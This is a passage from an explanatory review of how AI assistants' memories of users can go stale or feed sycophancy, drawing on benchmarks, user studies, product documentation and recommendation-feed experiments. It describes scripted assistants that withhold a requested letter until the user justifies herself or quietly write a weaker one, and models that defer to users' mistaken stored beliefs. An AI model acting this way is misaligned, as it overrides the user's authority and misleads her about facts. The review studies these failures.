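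Yang's coding of the models' answers suggests a second test, which is whether the user can still get what she asked for without conditions. Applied to Ruth's letter, the two tests give these results:

| What the assistant does | Advice or overriding? |
|---|---|
| Writes the letter, then mentions her reasons for keeping the agency | Advice, because the letter is ready to send |
| Asks whether she wants its view before it writes the letter | Advice, at the cost of an extra step |
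| Won't write the letter until she explains what has changed | Overriding, because she has to justify herself first |
| Writes a letter that only pauses the contract, without telling her | Overriding, and she may not notice |
| Makes her wait an hour because she set that rule | Neither, because it is following her own instruction |

Asking permission to comment is the hardest case because it respects Ruth's authority, but in the experiment it reduced sending about as much as open resistance did. Yang suggests asking only when the stakes are high enough. An assistant might ask before Ruth ends a contract but not before she cancels a meeting.

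Writing the letter first and commenting afterwards looks better, but none of the six groups had an assistant that did this, so its effect on people is unknown. Models can do it. GPT-5.5 wrote all 45 texts about Alex, and when the executive then asked for its opinion, it raised points from the earlier conversation all 45 times. If an assistant thinks a pause would be wiser than an ending, it can offer a second, clearly labeled letter.

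None of this settles which of a person's selves should count in general, and the formal models don't either. But a letter in Ruth's name is an easier case, because only the present Ruth can sign it.

### Old preferences in unrelated requests

A memory can also limit a user whose preferences have not changed. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. The assistant finds the stored preference and recommends fast tracks.

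Their benchmark, RPEval, pairs requests with remembered preferences. In each of 953 test cases, a model has to decide whether to ignore the preference, let it inform part of the answer, or let it dominate the answer. One of the errors they define is the "filter bubble", in which the assistant offers only what matches the preference even though more general suggestions would also suit the request. For example, if Ruth once liked a hotel chain and asks where to stay in a new city, the assistant might list only that chain's hotels.

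When the right decision was to ignore the preference, people did so 86 percent of the time and the four models did so 6 to 38 percent of the time. With three to eight irrelevant preferences, people ignored all of them in 75 percent of cases, and GPT-5 never did. Feng and colleagues made the benchmark hard on purpose by writing preferences to fit each request and label, so these results aren't error rates for everyday use. They also report that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the evidence is mixed. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did best with several irrelevant preferences but worst with one.

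Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, considers how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference applied:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

Someone who wanted fast music would be unlikely to ask for help falling asleep, so the first factor on the right is small for that intent. A language model ranks the possible intents on each factor, and the method picks the one with the best combined rank. In a test on problem cases from a commercial assistant, the method handled every preference correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for an ordinary prompt and 13 percent when the model was only reminded to judge whether each memory applied.

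RP-Reasoner relies on the wording of the request, so it probably helps more with irrelevant preferences than with stale ones. For example, the request "Find me a hotel" doesn't show whether Ruth still likes the chain.

### Deferring to the past or to the present

Yang describes lock-in as the counterpart of sycophancy, the better-known fault of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic assistant gives too much weight to what the user says now, while one with lock-in does so to what the user would have said before, judging by its record.

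Suppose Ruth praised the agency in March and calls it hopeless in June. A sycophantic assistant agrees without checking the agency's record of missed shifts. An assistant with lock-in defends the agency because she used to like it. If she wants a letter ending the contract, the assistant should normally go by what she says in June. If she asks how reliable the agency is, it should rely on the shift records, not on either of her opinions.

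An assistant with memory can make both errors at once, by deferring to a user's old belief about a matter of fact. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who once said their school had taught them that the Great Wall is visible from space. When the user later asks a neutral question about it, the assistant follows the old belief. Putting a mistaken memory like this before factual questions lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56 to 40 percent and raised the share of its answers that followed the misleading view from 24 to 52 percent.

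After a user changed a preference, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still relied on the outdated version 16 percent of the time when it read the whole conversation, but 41 percent of the time with the memory program Mem0 and 49 percent with LightMem. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) similarly reports more sycophancy with memory programs than with the plain chat history, and traces much of the increase to the step that extracts memories. A likely reason is that a short note keeps what the user believed but drops their doubts and the assistant's correction.

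The highest failure rates come from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models with a list of memories in the prompt. The median model failed on 97 percent of the questions designed to provoke sycophancy towards the user's stored beliefs. The median failure rate was 53 percent on another set of questions, where a memory from one area of life could leak into an unrelated answer.

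These figures overstate how often a single answer fails, because a model failed a question if any one of three answers was bad. The rates for single answers could be as low as 69 and 22 percent. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see these failures, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. Turning memory off substantially reduced the sycophancy failures, so memory does contribute to them.

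Results from real conversations are less extreme. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave several models either the full conversations or a profile distilled from them. The models advised on ten everyday conflicts in which, according to an online forum, the person asking had behaved badly. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had behaved badly.

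With the profile, the rate of sycophancy rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. With the full conversations, it rose by 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, may matter more than the profile's contents. The same memory can therefore lead an assistant either to defer too much to the present user or to hold users to their earlier choices.

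Simple remedies tend to reduce one problem but make another worse. Xiang and colleagues told the model to use memories only when appropriate. This helped when a memory conflicted with evidence, but made the model 13 to 21 points worse at using memories it should have used. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered its average accuracy by 10 to 28 points. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the models only memories that closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, sycophancy failures fell from 88 to 14 percent, but the models failed to make full use of helpful memories 97 percent of the time, up from 20 percent.

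Telling the assistant to follow whatever the user said last would have a similar side effect. It should help Ruth get her letter, but it could also make the assistant more willing to agree that the agency is unreliable.

### Five days with a personalized assistant

Most of these tests examine the assistant's answers, but *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) examined the people using it, in an experiment at Google DeepMind with 992 participants. Each person spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five consecutive days asking a chatbot for advice about relationships. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that had either summaries of their earlier conversations, a profile based on a long questionnaire, or no personal information.

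Most changes were the same in all three groups. Each day, people felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and reported more intimate conversations. Personalization made no detectable difference to any of these trends, although people clearly noticed it. Personalization also didn't make them regret sharing information or accept impossible suggestions more often.

Akbulut and colleagues plausibly attribute the shared changes to repeated use, but everyone in the study used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. The topics also changed from day to day, from an ideal relationship to an old hurt and a difficult conversation, which may explain some of the growing intimacy.

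Only one effect of personalization on the preregistered outcomes survived correction for multiple tests. After the study, people whose chatbot used the questionnaire were about 0.3 standard deviations more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people with the ordinary chatbot were. In exploratory analyses, the number of personal details people revealed grew slightly faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

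On the first day, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. Memory can't explain this, because the chatbot with memory had no earlier conversations to remember. But both groups' chatbots had the same instructions to personalize. As in the experiment with the students' profiles, the instructions may have had an effect of their own.

The lack of larger effects is only weak evidence that memory is harmless over a longer period. Closeness rose by 0.15 points a day with the ordinary chatbot and by an estimated 0.03 points more with memory, with a margin of error on that difference of about 0.06 either way. The extra rise could therefore be zero or more than half of the ordinary one. Five days is also too short to show whether any difference would add up over a year or disappear.

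The study also didn't measure whether the participants' own preferences changed. Participants answered survey questions about how they felt about the chatbot and about seeking advice, but not about whether they now wanted something different from a partner or friend, or from an assistant's replies. Nobody tested them again weeks later. The design didn't require anyone to reverse an earlier decision to test whether the chatbot would accept the change. On the last day, the oldest conversation in the chatbot's memory was four days old, which left very little time for a preference to become outdated.

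## Observation of systems in use: assistant memories and recommendation feeds

No experiment so far has followed people long enough for an assistant's profile of them to get old. Commercial assistants have had enough time, because ChatGPT has stored memories about some users since 2024. How those profiles change over time depends on how the companies maintain them.

### How ChatGPT and Claude keep memories

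ChatGPT's first memory system was a list of short notes called saved memories. The model wrote them during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip. OpenAI acknowledges in *Dreaming*, a product announcement from June 2026, that these notes tend to become wrong or irrelevant over time. According to a statement that Thurrott quotes, users also had to manage updates by hand, and notes could contradict one another.

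The newer system uses a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, to rewrite the memory as a whole, drawing on many past conversations. For example, when a trip ends, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

Unlike a trip, a taste for formal e-mails has no end date. OpenAI tests whether memory is current with requests whose right answer changes over time, and reports a substantial improvement. It describes a separate test for preferences, such as whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. Neither test, as described, includes a vegetarian who has started eating meat. An assistant could pass both and still fail to update in the ways HorizonBench was built to detect.

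Some users can switch back to the old list. According to OpenAI, its entries stay until the user deletes them, while details from past chats can change as ChatGPT revises what is useful to remember. The two designs probably fail in different ways. The list keeps Ruth's formal style long after she has dropped it, and a summary that favours recent information might lose the careful style she needs only before an audit.

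Claude, Anthropic's assistant, also generates memories by default. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* describes separate memories for separate projects, each with a daily summary that the user can edit, which should help with context switches. However, ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating tasks, share one memory, and TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* reports that users can't separate them while memory is on. Someone who is blunt in private chats and formal at work has to rely on the model to distinguish the two contexts.

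Both companies offer many controls, but most of them remove only part of a profile:

| Control | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: "Don't mention this again" | Reduces references to the information | The original source |
| ChatGPT: delete a chat | Removes the conversation | Any saved memory made from it |
| ChatGPT: delete a saved memory | Stops its use in later answers | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
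| ChatGPT: turn off "Reference chat history" | Schedules what ChatGPT remembered from chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Claude: turn memory off for one chat | Stops that chat from using or adding to memory | The chat itself, which later searches can find |
| Claude: reset memory | Permanently deletes all memories, including those for projects | No memories to return to |

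Correcting one preference can therefore take several steps. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users who want to remove a detail to look for it in the summary, the saved memories, old chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. For Ruth, that would include the insurer's e-mails in a connected mailbox.

ChatGPT can list the sources behind an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor and that the summary is also incomplete. OpenAI's page gives time limits for deleting data but none for how long a preference should count.

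### When a memory conflicts with an instruction

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In April 2025, it already allowed a user's history to override the weakest default rules without an explicit request (OpenAI, 2025). The October 2026 version added a section on memories and other context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a preference the model infers from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level.

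So if Ruth asks for a two-line e-mail, she should get one, whatever the memory holds about formal e-mails. If she had once told the assistant herself to write full e-mails, both would be explicit instructions, and this rule wouldn't determine which takes priority. Earlier versions of the Spec let a later instruction replace an earlier one at the same level. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

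Most of Ruth's requests don't mention length, and for those the assistant's memory matters more than it used to. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style rules so that style can adapt to what people prefer. With fewer general defaults, more of the draft depends on her profile, so an outdated profile can do more damage.

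The Spec also covers overreaction. KIberblick reports that the model shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. This keeps the assistant from permanently adopting a lawyer's tone with Ruth after one legal letter. Applied strictly, the rule would also make the assistant slower to adapt when her preferences do change, since people seldom say that a request is meant to last. If she asked for a shorter draft every day for a month, each request would still count as a one-off.

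When a user reverses a decision, as in Ruth's letter ending the contract with the driver agency, the relevant passage is about predicting what a user would want on reflection. The model may raise overlooked consequences, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made", a phrase Mowshowitz quotes. So it shouldn't quietly write a letter that only suspends the contract, as one of the scripted assistants in Yang's experiment did.

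The Spec doesn't rule out asking first. By Mowshowitz's account, the model should check with the user when it expects they might not endorse the request on reflection. Asking first made Yang's participants less likely to send any letter. A model that asks first could therefore follow the Spec and still make it harder for people to change their minds.

These are rules for how models should behave, and OpenAI states that its models don't yet fully reflect them. When OpenAI tested compliance with an earlier version of the Spec, GPT-4o followed it 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. These scores average over every kind of behaviour in the Spec, so they don't measure how often a model follows an old memory over the user's current preference.

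### An audit of 2,050 memories

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about its users. Eighty regular users from Europe, the United States and elsewhere requested copies of their data under the GDPR, the European data protection law, and donated them. Sixty-five had memory entries, 2,050 in all, or about 32 each.

The researchers searched the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "save". They found such a phrase in only 84 cases and concluded that ChatGPT had saved the other 96 percent of entries without being asked. This search misses requests worded differently, and the phrases the paper lists are all English, although some participants mainly used other languages. The true share of user requests may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that most people's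 profiles consist of notes they never asked for.

GPT-4o then sorted the entries by content. It labeled 28 percent as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7 percent as containing especially sensitive data, mostly about health. These figures are rough, because two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with the model's labels for personal data only 73 percent of the time. Agreement was higher for its labels for mental states, at 93 percent. According to those labels, 52 percent of entries described a mental state, most often a desire, which appeared in 781 entries, or 38 percent of the total.

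Dash and colleagues regard desires and intentions as durable and emotions as passing, and conclude that ChatGPT favours lasting information. But they sorted memory entries by type and didn't check how long any of them stayed true. For example, when one participant asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, ChatGPT saved that he wanted to improve his energy levels through his diet, which may have been a long-term goal or a wish he had only that day.

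The paper's best-known figure is that 84 percent of memories are "directly grounded in user context". This figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, not the share of memories that are accurate. For example, if Ruth once wrote "My old boss prefers long e-mails" and the assistant stored "Prefers long e-mails", every word would match even though the memory is wrong about Ruth.

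The overlap also depends on which text a memory entry is compared with. It averaged 47 percent with the message that prompted the entry, 63 percent with the user's side of the conversation so far, and 84 percent with a history that included earlier memories. A longer text will contain more of any entry's words by chance. The researchers also suggest that earlier memories influence later ones. If so, one mistaken memory could help produce the next.

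A better measure of faithfulness comes from GPT-4o's judgments of whether each entry followed from what the user had said:

| Judgment | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

In one of the weakly supported memory entries, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana based on the request "Give me bands like Nirvana". Some entries scored low only because their evidence was in an uploaded file that the judge didn't have access to. If the judgments are right, users with saved memories had an average of about three entries with little or no support.

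The audit measured whether entries were accurate when ChatGPT wrote them, not whether they stayed accurate. Ruth's "Prefers formal, complete e-mails" would have counted as well supported during her years at the insurer and would still count today. The donated files include dates, so researchers could go back to the same people, show them each entry and ask whether it still holds. That would give the first estimate of how quickly real memories go out of date. The estimate would apply only to the saved-memory list, because the audited entries come from that system and not from the newer summaries.

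### What recommendation feeds have shown

Recommendation feeds have adapted to individuals for much longer than assistants have, and researchers have been able to run large randomized experiments on them. The results are clearer on whether feeds narrow the range of things people consume than on whether they change what people want.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette et al., 2020) reports an experiment on Spotify. Some users got podcast recommendations based on the music they had listened to, and others got podcasts popular in their demographic group. Personalization increased podcast streams by 29 percent and reduced the diversity of what the average person streamed by 11.5 percent. Diversity across all users together rose by 6 percent, so users differed more from one another. Listening also changed in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't touched, which suggests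 the recommendations had some influence on what people chose for themselves.

Longer records are less conclusive. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020), Anderson and colleagues found that listening through recommendations was associated with lower diversity, and that people whose listening broadened over time had shifted towards finding music themselves. But people chose how much to use recommendations, so recommendations may have narrowed their listening, or people with narrower listening may have used recommendations more. In *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (2014), Nguyen and colleagues found that the range of films recommended on the film site MovieLens narrowed slightly over time, but less so for users who followed the recommendations.

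The largest experiments on attitudes mostly detected no effect. Around the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the usual ranked feed with a chronological one for three months for some consenting Facebook and Instagram users, in a study with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and detected no effect on any of eight measures of attitude.

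These null results cover three months in people who had already used the normal feed for years. An experiment on X suggests why that earlier use matters. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not cause a comparable shift back, partly because people kept following the new accounts that the algorithm had led them to follow.

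Narrowing probably happens with assistants too, because it doesn't require anyone's preferences to change. If a profile leads an assistant to suggest only familiar hotels, Ruth sees fewer alternatives, even if she would have liked them. The result from X may also apply to assistants. If Ruth has adopted the assistant's templates and her colleagues have learned to expect them, turning off its memory won't undo that.

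The null results on attitudes are less reassuring for assistants than they look. A feed shows other people's posts, which the reader can scroll past, while an assistant writes sentences that go out under the user's name, and the experiments found that slanted suggestions can shift the writer's opinions. Political loyalties are also probably harder to shift than a preference for long or short e-mails. On the other hand, feeds serve a company's interest in attention more directly than drafting tools do, so the narrowing on Spotify may be smaller elsewhere. The simulated feedback loops described earlier can't show how large it would be.

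### Chatbot vocabulary in writing and speech

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, words that it favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) measured this in more than 15 million abstracts by comparing each word's actual use with a projection of its earlier trend. If a word was projected to appear in 1 percent of abstracts but appeared in 6 percent, something new affected at least 5 percent of them. By combining many words, they estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of abstracts published in 2024.

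That is an estimate of how much text people produced with AI. It can't show whether anyone's habits changed, because a researcher who pastes an abstract into ChatGPT may write exactly as before when she writes without it.

Speech is better evidence of people's habits than writing. Yakura and colleagues studied about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, first released in 2024. Words that ChatGPT overuses became abruptly more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts written with a chatbot's help, which is less likely in conversation. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) therefore examined 22 million words of unscripted talk from science and technology podcasts. The words that ChatGPT overuses became moderately more frequent after 2022,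 while their synonyms showed no consistent trend.

It seems likely that some people now say these words without help. The recordings don't show whether speakers picked them up from chatbots, colleagues or reading, and people on technology podcasts probably use chatbots more than most. The increase is compatible with the results from the German fan-fiction archive, since a handful of words is a small part of anyone's style, and everyone can adopt "delve" while the rest of their style still differs.

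### What outsiders can't see

The donated data show what ChatGPT stored, but not which memories shaped a particular answer. Outside researchers also can't observe the background process that rewrites a summary, so they can't tell whether an old preference disappeared because of new evidence or because the system was replaced. Users' complaints about assistants that resist a change of mind don't provide this information either. The companies have the logs, but even they have no record of what users would have written unaided. Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a meeting at Stanford, notes that benchmarks measure isolated tasks, while the influence of memory systems accumulates over months and years. It recommends that each entry include its source, date and a level of confidence, and that users be able to see and correct what a model has inferred about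 them.

To test for lock-in, a company could randomly assign how much memory an assistant keeps. Among consenting users with at least two years of history, half would keep the whole memory and half would keep only the last three months. All of them would regularly choose between two unlabeled drafts, one from their assistant and one written without a profile, and would report events such as a new job. Simply comparing people who keep memory on with people who turn it off wouldn't identify lock-in, because the second group may have turned it off after bad experiences.

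Old memories contain useful information as well as stale preferences, so the overall difference between the groups would mix the two. The telling comparison is between people who changed and people who didn't. With invented numbers for how often users prefer the assistant's draft:

| | Whole memory | Last three months only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users whose circumstances stayed the same | 80% | 74% | +6 points |
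| Users who started a new job | 55% | 67% | −12 points |

Old memories help the first group by 6 points and hurt the second by 12. The 18-point gap between these effects would be evidence of lock-in, as long as the three months mostly fall after the job change. Because people aren't randomly assigned to new jobs, the researchers would also need to check that the two groups don't differ in other ways that affect how useful old memories are.

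This experiment could miss preference shaping, because someone who had learned to like long drafts would choose them in either group. Detecting it would take a longer version of the writing-style study proposed earlier, which compares people's unaided writing and choices before and after a period of using an assistant.
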